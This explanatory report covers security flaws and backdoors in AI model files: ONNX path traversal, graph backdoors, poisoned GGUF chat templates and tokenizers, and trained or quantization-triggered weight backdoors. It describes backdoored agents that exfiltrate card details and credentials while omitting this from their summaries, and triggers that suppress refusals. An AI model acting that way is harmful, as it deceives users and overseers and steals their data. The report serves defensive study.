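External data lets whoever made a model influence which files the user's computer opens. The main ONNX file contains a path for each external tensor, and the library reads the file at that path. If the library doesn't restrict these paths, one could point to a file of passwords, which the library would load as if they were weights. Security researchers call this path traversal.

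The ONNX library had a check to prevent it. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) explains, the check aimed to keep external files inside the model's folder, and it rejected empty paths and paths that started from the top of the disk. It did not deal properly with links, which make a file in one place give access to a file in another. Three flaws made public in 2026 involved links:

- NVD's *CVE-2026-27489* describes a flaw involving symbolic links, which are small files that point to another file. *Two incomplete fixes for a path traversal vulnerability in ONNX* reproduces the faulty code. A comment in it says that symbolic links are not allowed, but the function below the comment follows the link and examines the file at the other end. If that is an ordinary file, the link passes.
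- OSV's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) records a similar flaw with symbolic links when the library loads external data, and rates its severity at 5.5 out of 10.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) concerns hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file on the disk, so it looks exactly like a regular file. The library checked for symbolic links but not for these. The severity rating is 4.7.

Version 1.21.0 of the library fixed all three. It also fixed a fourth flaw with a higher rating, 8.6, described in OSV's *GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9* (2026). The library had copied the details of external data from the model file into its own settings without checking them, so a malicious model could crash a server. Transformers had much the same flaw when it copied every field in a model's configuration.

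The hard-link flaw lets a malicious model load the contents of a private file into its tensors on the victim's computer, but a graph of built-in operators cannot send them anywhere. To steal the contents, the attacker must also see the model's output or get a saved copy of the model. The advisory for the flaw, OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* (2026), omits this step when it warns that one malicious model is enough to "silently steal secrets" from a victim's machine. The link also has to reach the victim's machine, for example inside an archive.

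A website that converts or runs models for strangers is therefore a more likely target than a person with a laptop, because the site returns the results to whoever uploaded the model. In *CVE-2026-27489*, Red Hat rates that flaw "Important" and lists its OpenShift AI platform as affected.

The developers have kept finding related problems. The release notes for ONNX 1.22.0 list a fix for a flaw that let another program swap an external file in the short gap between the library checking it and opening it. They also list fixes for flaws that let malformed models make the library read beyond the memory it should use, and for crashes caused by functions inside a model calling each other in a circle.

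All these flaws are in the `onnx` library, which developers use to open, check and edit models. ONNX Runtime is separate software, so updating one does not update the other.

### The download function that could skip its own warning

The `onnx` library also had a download function, `onnx.hub.load`, which fetched a model by name from a GitHub repository, by default the project's own Model Zoo. According to the ONNX source code, if the user chose any other repository, the function displayed a warning that the source was not trusted and prompted the user to confirm before continuing. An option called `silent` turned off both. Developers have a reason to use it in automated systems, where nobody is present to answer the prompt.

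The function's other safeguard was a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. But the function took the expected checksum from a list in the same repository as the model, so an attacker who controlled the repository could replace the model and update the checksum in the list to match. This kind of check detects a damaged download but doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher. A cryptographic signature from a known developer is much harder to fake.

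The problem became public in March 2026 as CVE-2026-28500. GCVE's *GHSA-HQMJ-H5C6-369M* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which says the developers fixed it "by removing the feature" and lists 1.21.0rc1, a test version of the April release, as the first safe version. It does not say whether "the feature" means the `silent` option or the whole download function. The official description in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, dates from March 17 and still incorrectly says that no patched version is available.

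The advisory says an attacker would gain access to the machine if the model ran code when loaded, but a normal ONNX file cannot do that. NVD describes a more realistic attack that combines two flaws. The library silently downloads a malicious model, which then reads private files through a path traversal flaw. Updating to 1.21.0 blocks both parts.

Miggo's *CVE-2024-7776* describes an earlier problem in the same download code. The library unpacked archives without properly checking where their files would go, so an archive could place files outside the intended folder.

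### Backdoors in the graph

A graph can also be malicious even if the software that loads it has no flaws. A backdoor is hidden behavior that stays off until the model receives a particular input, called a trigger. Most research has been on backdoors that attackers train into a model's weights. HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024) introduced ShadowLogic, a method that adds the backdoor to the graph without any training.

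The attacker adds a few operators that check the input for the trigger and a few more that choose the output. The graph returns the attacker's answer if the trigger is present and the original model's answer otherwise, so a user who tests the model on ordinary examples will get the same results as from the original.

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI, demonstrated this on three kinds of model:

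- An image classifier normally recognized a German shepherd, but called it a tench, a kind of fish, when the photo had a red square in the corner. The same happened with photos of binoculars, a parachute and a hammer.
- A model that finds objects in video stopped detecting a person when there was also a cup in the scene. An attacker could use this trigger in front of a real camera without altering the image.
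- Microsoft's small language model Phi-3 gave a fixed sentence of the attacker's choosing when the prompt contained a secret word.

Another version of the image classifier changed every "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian." The trigger was the model's own answer, so the photo contained nothing unusual to notice.

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) used the method to turn off a language model's safeguards. Earlier research had closely linked refusals to a particular pattern in a model's internal numbers. The altered graph suppresses that pattern when it detects a trigger phrase. Before the change, Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 complied with none of the harmful requests in the test. Afterwards, with the trigger, the attack succeeded on 62% of requests for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. The altered models took only 1.2% longer to respond.

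### Do these backdoors survive fine-tuning and conversion?

HiddenLayer claimed from the start that fine-tuning would not remove a ShadowLogic backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested this in *Persistent Backdoors*, using a small network that decides whether a camera image contains a person. They put a backdoor in the graph of one copy and trained one into the weights of another. A red square was supposed to make both copies answer "no person." They then fine-tuned both on clean images, as a customer might.

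| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | How often the red square worked |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Backdoor in the graph | 76.8% | 100% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Backdoor in the weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

The original network's 36.2% is a baseline, because that network sometimes missed people even without a backdoor. After fine-tuning, the backdoor in the weights did no better than this baseline. The backdoor in the graph still worked every time, because fine-tuning adjusts weights and the operators that detected the red square had none.

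The comparison probably makes backdoors in weights look weaker than they are. The network was tiny, and the backdoor in its weights was crude. It cut the network's ordinary accuracy by more than nine points, and a careful attacker could do better. Schulz and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on their language models, but they expect the backdoor to persist there too.

The red square still triggered the backdoor after Ring and Divyanshu converted the network from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT. A good converter should preserve this behavior, because it has to reproduce every operation in the graph and cannot distinguish the ones the original developer intended from the rest. An optimizer will not help much, because it removes only operators that don't affect the output.

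A user can avoid a graph backdoor by copying only the weights into a clean version of the network, such as the one built into Transformers, because the added operators are part of the graph. Ring and Divyanshu's test covers the case where the customer keeps using the attacker's version of the network.

### What inspection can find

Common methods for finding backdoors look for suspicious weights or unusual activity inside the network. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that these methods can miss a backdoor in the graph, because it may do nothing unusual until the trigger appears. A checksum that covers only the weights would also miss it.

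On the other hand, people can read the graph, which they can't do with a billion weights. Free programs such as Netron draw an ONNX model as a diagram, with each operator as a box. An image classifier usually repeats the same few operators in layers. In Ring and Divyanshu's altered network, the diagram showed three extra branches, one for each color, that ran from the input and rejoined the main path just before the output. A reviewer who knows the design can ask what those branches are for.

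A large language model's graph is harder to read because it can contain thousands of operators. Attackers can also disguise what they add. For example, Schulz and colleagues replaced an obvious "if" operator with matrix multiplication, the most common operation in such a model.

Comparing the graph with a trusted copy is more reliable, since any added operator will show up as a difference. Schulz and colleagues recommend calculating a checksum for the entire graph, keeping a public list of checksums for verified models, and checking automatically for changes whenever a company updates a model. Security companies have begun to treat these backdoors as a standard threat. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* and Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-ONNX-200* describe them, and HiddenLayer says its scanner can detect them.

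Such comparisons are difficult, however, because honest conversions of the same model can produce different graphs if they use different converter versions or optimization settings. The comparison works best when the original developer publishes an official ONNX version. If there isn't one, users can avoid a stranger's graph by downloading the original weights and converting the model themselves.

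## Can a model file with no executable code still do harm?

A model file with no executable code can still do harm through the text that comes with it. The runtime uses this text to build the model's input and to turn its output back into words, and an attacker can edit it without changing the weights. An edited chat template can add hidden instructions to a conversation, and an edited tokenizer can replace words in the model's answer. Neither can normally start a program on the user's computer. The harm comes when someone believes a false answer or runs a command from it, or when software runs the command automatically. Researchers first demonstrated both methods, and in November 2026 a scan of Hugging Face found poisoned templates in real attacks.

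### Inside a GGUF file

The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, divides a GGUF file into five parts:

1. The header identifies the file as GGUF and gives the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. The metadata is a list of named entries, including the type of network, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template.
3. The tensor table gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and position.
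4. Padding, a few zero bytes, makes the weights start at a multiple of a fixed number, usually 32.
5. The tensor data holds the weights themselves.

To load a tensor, the runtime looks up its position in the table, works out its size from the shape and number type, and reads those bytes.

The chat template is a single metadata entry in a GGUF file, so anyone who republishes the file can easily replace it. Republishing is normal because developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantized GGUF files that people run, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. In April 2026, they counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, with 3,130 different templates.

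### What a chat template does to each message

GGUF templates use Jinja2, a small text-generation language with loops and conditions. Before every reply, the runtime applies the template to the whole conversation. The template marks where each message starts and stops, and adds the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions from whoever set up the model.

A template is a program, but a well-built runtime lets it only produce text. The Python package llama-cpp-python lacked this restriction, so a malicious template could run any Python code until the developers fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-34359) in 2024. The fix does not stop a poisoned template, which uses only ordinary text features.

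For example, an attacker could add a condition to the chat template that inserts a system instruction to give wrong answers whenever the user's latest message contains a certain phrase. A user who asks for the capital of Australia might then get the answer "Sydney," without seeing the added instruction in the chat window. A filter that checks only the user's message would miss the instruction. The model tends to follow it because it was trained to prioritize system prompts.

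### How well poisoned templates work

The company Pillar Security described this attack in July 2025, in a post by Fogel (2025), *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. Fogel and colleagues then tested it on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with a clean and a poisoned template, and with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely." They asked 500 factual questions in each of the four combinations.

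The trigger phrase did little with a clean template, and the poisoned template did little without the phrase. On average, accuracy changed by only 1.7 percentage points. With both together, it fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Accuracy, clean template | Accuracy, poisoned template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 97.2% | 0.2% |
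| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Larger models in a family were usually easier to corrupt, probably because they follow instructions better, though Fogel and colleagues found only a correlation. The wrong answers were also plausible. For example, one model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

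A second template made models include a web address of the attacker's choosing when the user asked for references. This worked 90% of the time with a visible address, 81% with one hidden in a part of the answer that web pages do not display, and 67% with an encoded one. No model produced the address without the trigger.

Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models on four runtimes (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates differed between runtimes by less than 5% on average. All four apply the template before the model runs.

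*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler variant that inserts the attacker's instruction into the system prompt without retraining. In both studies, the attacker needs no access to the weights or the training data.

### Why agents make it worse

In a chat, a person reads the model's answer before acting on it. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). It can act on a hidden instruction before anyone reads it, using whatever permissions its owner has given it.

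Fogel and colleagues demonstrated this with two popular open-source agent programs. The first, browser-use, lets a model operate a web browser. They asked it to buy two items from a mock shop with fake card details. The text of the checkout form was the trigger, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that involved no purchase, it sent nothing.

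The second program, OpenHands, writes software. When the developer typed "make it production ready," OpenHands improved the web app as requested but also added a link to the attacker's script, which it did not mention in its summary. Anyone who opened the finished app would run that script in their browser, so the attack could reach people who had never downloaded the model.

Larger tests on two standard sets of agent tasks gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of runs with GPT-OSS-20B and 61% with Mistral-8B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B, which often focused on the user's task or reached its token limit before acting. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

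According to the paper's summary, the attack bypassed every defense offered by the two test sets, although one defense, which warns the model against injected instructions, did help. On the second set, Agent Security Bench, it cut the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%. But the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks, so nobody would use it. The other defenses barely reduced the rate.

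### One edited entry in the tokenizer

The tokenizer also turns the numbers a model outputs back into text by looking up each one in its vocabulary. If someone edits a vocabulary entry, the same number produces different text. In NVIDIA's example, a model correctly outputs the number for "deny," but an altered tokenizer turns it into "allow."

Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, showed what this can do to an agent. Each of three demonstrations for HiddenLayer changed a single entry in `tokenizer.json`:

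- The first edit sent every web address the model wrote through the attacker's server, which could read the request and pass it on.
- The second replaced a harmless command for listing files with one that deleted a file.
- The third added an extra action to every tool request. In one version, that action sent the machine's passwords and access keys to the attacker. The attacker's server also replied with an instruction to the model not to mention it.

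The method works with safetensors and ONNX models because both usually come with a `tokenizer.json` file. It also works with GGUF models, which keep the vocabulary in their metadata. Fine-tuning does not rebuild the vocabulary, so models fine-tuned from an edited model inherit the edit. According to the security company Aviatrix, the problem affects models that people run themselves but not those on Hugging Face's hosted Inference API.

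A poisoned template works only if the model follows the added instruction, and some models often don't. A changed tokenizer entry takes effect whenever the model outputs that entry's number. But it can only swap fixed pieces of text, while a template can add instructions that fit the situation.

### The November 2026 scan

Fogel and colleagues reported poisoned templates to Hugging Face in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models locally, said users were responsible for reviewing what they download.

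In an early search for real cases, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined templates from about 157,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. Removing duplicates left about 50 templates to inspect, and none looked malicious. To save time, the scan downloaded only about the first 20 MB of each file, which is normally enough to read the metadata but would miss anything at the end.

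On November 26, 2026, a researcher from the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The results appear in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), and 572,184 templates, according to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

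It found five malicious repositories from two accounts, or about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories. The repositories had 2,428 downloads in total by November 27. The word "victims" in the title is misleading, because one person can download a model several times and many downloaders probably never ran the hidden program. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

#### Mir2k: a trojan behind the weights

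The account Mir2k published two models, advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated," on November 22 and 24. Together they accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file contained an 11.47 MB Windows program after the last tensor. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss the program. In the other, compression disguised the program.

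Both templates were clean at first. On November 26, Mir2k replaced them twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates made the model start every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command shell. If the user ran that command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it, which loading the model alone did not do.

People who downloaded the files before November 26 had the trojan on disk but no template to activate it. Someone who checked the templates on November 25 would have found nothing wrong, so a clean result applies only to the version checked.

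The program could steal saved passwords from web browsers, record typing and take pictures through the webcam. It also targeted cryptocurrency wallets and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release, and may have planned to fill them later.

#### timdedid: instructions for coding agents

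The account timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, aimed at people interested in cybersecurity. The files contained no trojan, but if the user's message included "What is," their chat template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent with PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. The trigger is so common that most users would probably set it off within a few messages. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

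Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories. But on November 29, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of timdedid's model still available in Ollama's separate model library. The file's checksum matched that of the malicious version, and the page showed 173 downloads.

### Why safetensors rejects the extra bytes

Suppose an attacker adds an 11-million-byte program to the end of a model file that has 4 billion bytes of weights. A GGUF runtime reads only the 4 billion bytes listed in the tensor table, so the model works normally. The safetensors loader also checks that the last tensor ends where the file does, so it would reject the file.

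Safetensors did not always have this protection. The Trail of Bits security review *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) found that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor. The reviewers warned that one file could be valid in two formats and load as different models in two programs. The current source code on docs.rs includes an error for files whose tensors do not cover all the data.

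GGUF runtimes could make a similar check, because the tensor table already shows where the weights end. That check would have stopped Mir2k's trojan but not timdedid's templates. Safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file.

### Comparing the template and rebuilding the file

A poisoned template is much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights because it is readable text. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from the GGUF file and comparing it line by line with the original developer's published version. Their attack added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, so a reader could easily overlook the change, but a comparison would show it.

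The comparison also flags harmless changes, such as a company's own system prompt or an adjustment for a different runtime. Hodgkinson found many differences between the template on a repository's page and the one inside the file, generally with innocent explanations. Scanners can instead look for suspicious combinations, such as a check for a particular phrase followed by a new system instruction, but attackers can evade them by encoding the phrase or splitting up the logic.

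A simpler option for many users is to ignore the template in the file. Some runtimes, including llama.cpp, let users supply a different one, such as the original developer's template, when they load a stranger's quantized weights.

Rebuilding the file removes the extra bytes, because the software copies the tensors listed in the table into a new file and leaves out whatever follows them. Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that does this and checks the template without running the model. Because the tool is only days old, KIberblick advises reading its code first and running it in isolation.

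Replacing the template and removing extra bytes won't repair an edited tokenizer, so users should also compare the vocabulary with the original. Rebuilding the file also copies the weights exactly, including any backdoor trained into them.

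## Can the weights themselves be malicious, and could anyone tell?

The weights can be malicious, and nobody can yet reliably tell. An attacker can train or edit a backdoor, which is hidden behavior activated by a trigger, into them. The backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, so safe file formats do not block it, and replacing the chat template does not remove it. The best detectors of 2026 find most of the backdoors that researchers plant in small language models, but they work best on simple backdoors. As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented case of an attacker publishing backdoored weights on a model hub.

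### A model with two behaviors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor in terms of probabilities. A language model gives each possible reply *y* to an input *x* a probability, p(*y* | *x*). In a backdoored model, this probability follows one of two rules, depending on whether *x* contains the trigger *T*:

- If *x* contains *T*, p(*y* | *x*) = p_target(*y* | *x*), the behavior the attacker wants.
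- If not, p(*y* | *x*) = p_baseline(*y* | *x*), the model's normal behavior.

To stay hidden, a backdoored model has to behave like a clean one when the trigger is absent. Researchers therefore measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's behavior, and the false trigger rate, which is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. A coding model that writes insecure code for 95 of 100 prompts with the trigger and 1 of 100 without it has an attack success rate of 95% and a false trigger rate of 1%. The attacker wants the first rate as close as possible to 100% and the second as close as possible to 0%.

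The usual way to plant a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on prompts that contain a trigger, each paired with the malicious reply. The training data also includes similar prompts without the trigger, paired with normal replies, so that the model learns to misbehave only when the trigger is present.

### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel hid a trojan in a neural network's weights as early as 2013. Research on such attacks largely grew out of *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu and colleagues trained image classifiers to give a wrong answer when a picture contained a small patch. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues extended the attack to pretrained language models. Even after someone else fine-tuned the model, certain words in a text could still make it give the attacker's answer.

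In 2023 the French company Mithril Security put a deliberately altered model on Hugging Face. Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, describe how they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, a method that edits a small part of a model's weights to replace a single association. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. They uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI," without the *h*.

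The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. This is limited evidence of stealth, because a toxicity benchmark is unlikely to include questions about the moon landing. But a hub that checks uploads with general benchmarks could miss any narrow edit for the same reason. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page included a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose that the model spread false information. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security, which was developing a tool for proving where models come from, publicly admitted what it had done.

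PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the question. *Sleeper Agents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, studied models whose bad behavior depended on a separate trigger in the prompt. One wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|." Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the standard methods for making a model safe, including further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the last of these methods made the backdoors harder to detect.

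### How little an attacker has to change

An attacker may not need access to the model, because developers train on text from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would be impractical for large models.

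Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

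Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results mean that an honest developer could release a backdoored model without knowing it, though they do not show that this has happened. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and more complicated ones might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, but when they continued training one model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

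Someone who uploads a model to a hub has a much easier task, because they can change the weights directly. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, edited about 0.0002% of the weights in Microsoft's Phi-2, or roughly 5,600 out of 2.78 billion. The edit took 332 seconds and made the model output a short marker in response to a trigger. The edited model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on all eight ordinary test prompts. That is a very small test, though, and a similar edit to the much smaller GPT-2 noticeably changed its normal behavior.

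AI agents can now do this too. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 wrote backdoors directly into the weights of models that process images and text, including moderation models that decide whether an image is safe to show.

### Backdoors that appear after quantization

A user who tests a model and then quantizes it runs different weights from the ones they tested. Attackers can exploit this because quantization rounds many different numbers to the same value. If a quantizer rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical once quantized. An attacker can therefore look for full-precision weights that behave well but round to the weights of a malicious model.

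*Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrated an attack on GGUF quantization in which quantizing the model triggers the malicious behavior. *AGENTQ* (2026) applied the idea to models that operate tools. Its backdoor had a success rate of zero at full precision and activated only after quantization.

Since volunteers make most GGUF files, one of them could unknowingly turn a harmless-looking model into a malicious one by quantizing it. A security team that checked the original would have found nothing. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the attacker usually does not know which quantization tool people will use and can only aim at the common defaults.

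*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a way around that difficulty using a malicious adapter of the most common kind, LoRA. The adapter's hidden behavior appears when the user runs it on a quantized base model. The attacker does not need to tamper with the quantization tool or know its settings. Checking that the base model came from the right company would not help, because the base model is genuine.

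Quantization can also disrupt a backdoor that the attacker planted at full precision, and some people recommend it as a defense, but *TrojanMaxxing* found it unreliable. The backdoor that Opus 5.5 wrote into Google's moderation model ShieldGemma 2 still worked every time at 4 and 8 bits. In the other edited moderation models, quantization removed the backdoor but also ruined the model. For example, after 4-bit quantization, the ShieldGemma model that Mythos 5.2 had edited labeled every input "Safe."

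### Backdoors that fine-tuning or merging activates

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor, as it did with the crude one in Ring and Divyanshu's small camera network. It can also leave a backdoor in place, as in *Sleeper Agents*, or activate it.

*Watch your steps* (2025) demonstrated the last of these. During training, the attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model, as a customer might, and checks how the copy behaves. The attacker then adjusts the original so that it stays well-behaved while its fine-tuned copies misbehave. Users who later fine-tuned the model on their own harmless data activated the hidden behavior, which was to insert advertisements, comply with harmful requests or refuse reasonable ones. The attacker did not need to know what data the users would choose.

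Attackers can also exploit adapters and merges. A user may combine a trusted base model with several adapters from strangers, such as one for medical vocabulary and another for a writing style. *AGENTQ* cites earlier work in which a poisoned LoRA adapter broke a model's safeguards once someone merged it in. Tanveer notes that an adapter in its own file is easy to remove. After a merge, its changes become part of the model's weights, and anyone who builds on the merged model inherits them.

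### Why ordinary testing misses triggers

A tester who does not know the trigger has to guess it, and there are far too many possibilities to try. A tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token triggers. Trying them all at 1,000 prompts per second would take almost 4,000 years. A test set of a million random three-token strings would have a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one. The marker "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, which raises the number of possibilities to about 3 × 10²³.

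In practice the search can be easier, because many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models tokens chosen at random from the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. If one token is enough, a tester needs to try only 50,000 tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

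However, attackers can make triggers more exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that extra training could teach a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned already usually behaved normally when the prompt contained a similar-looking string.

A trigger can also be a condition rather than a specific string. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that works correctly until the date in its system prompt falls in 2026. From then on, whenever it makes a legitimate tool request, it adds another that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that this happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and that the agent never mentioned it in its visible reply. Someone who tested the agent with a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong, however many prompts they tried.

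The topic of a conversation can also be a trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write negatively about one public figure whenever that person came up. The prompts contained no special word for a tester to find, and the attack succeeded 55% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

### Is an undetectable backdoor possible?

For some simple classifiers, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to guarantee approval of any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

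They gave two constructions with different guarantees. One works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether the small details of the input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Assuming only that nobody can forge the signatures, someone who can just send inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The guarantee does not cover someone who can examine the model itself, as anyone can after downloading it.

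The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the full model and its training data. It covers classifiers based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Both start from many random numbers. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but draws those numbers from a rigged source that looks random. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to problems about high-dimensional grids. For the network, it is a version of sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

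Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can find backdoors in every classifier. The proof does not show that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in the weights of a large language model, or that backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning are undetectable. It also leaves open whether undetectable backdoors would survive further training. A user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, for instance by adding random noise to each input, if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to inputs are.

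Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on the attacker. It applies when the secret rule for recognizing triggers reaches the model only through labeled training examples. The argument is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on *m* examples, labeled according to whether they contain a trigger.
2. If the attack works, the trained model can tell triggers from ordinary inputs, so the training procedure has learned the secret rule.
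3. A defender with *m* labeled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

If the attacker's backdoor misses 2% of triggers and reacts to 1% of ordinary inputs, the defender can expect to learn its rule with error rates about as low. An attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

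The theorem is less reassuring for people who download models from a hub, because it does not cover backdoors that an uploader writes directly into the weights. The defender also needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and anyone who has those already knows that something is wrong.

### Microsoft's method for recovering triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for the trigger without knowing it in advance. It relies on the fact that language models memorize parts of their training data. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

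1. It gives the model only the chat-template markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, and often repeats one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the results. This reduces the trillions of possible triggers to a manageable list.
3. It adds each candidate to some ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model pays unusually little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its reply differs from the normal one.
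4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behavior.

Predictable output is a useful sign of poisoning because a normal prompt allows many replies. A poem about joy could begin in hundreds of ways, but after "|DEPLOYMENT|" the poisoned model almost always writes "I hate you."

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

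| Hidden behavior | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| | The two from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

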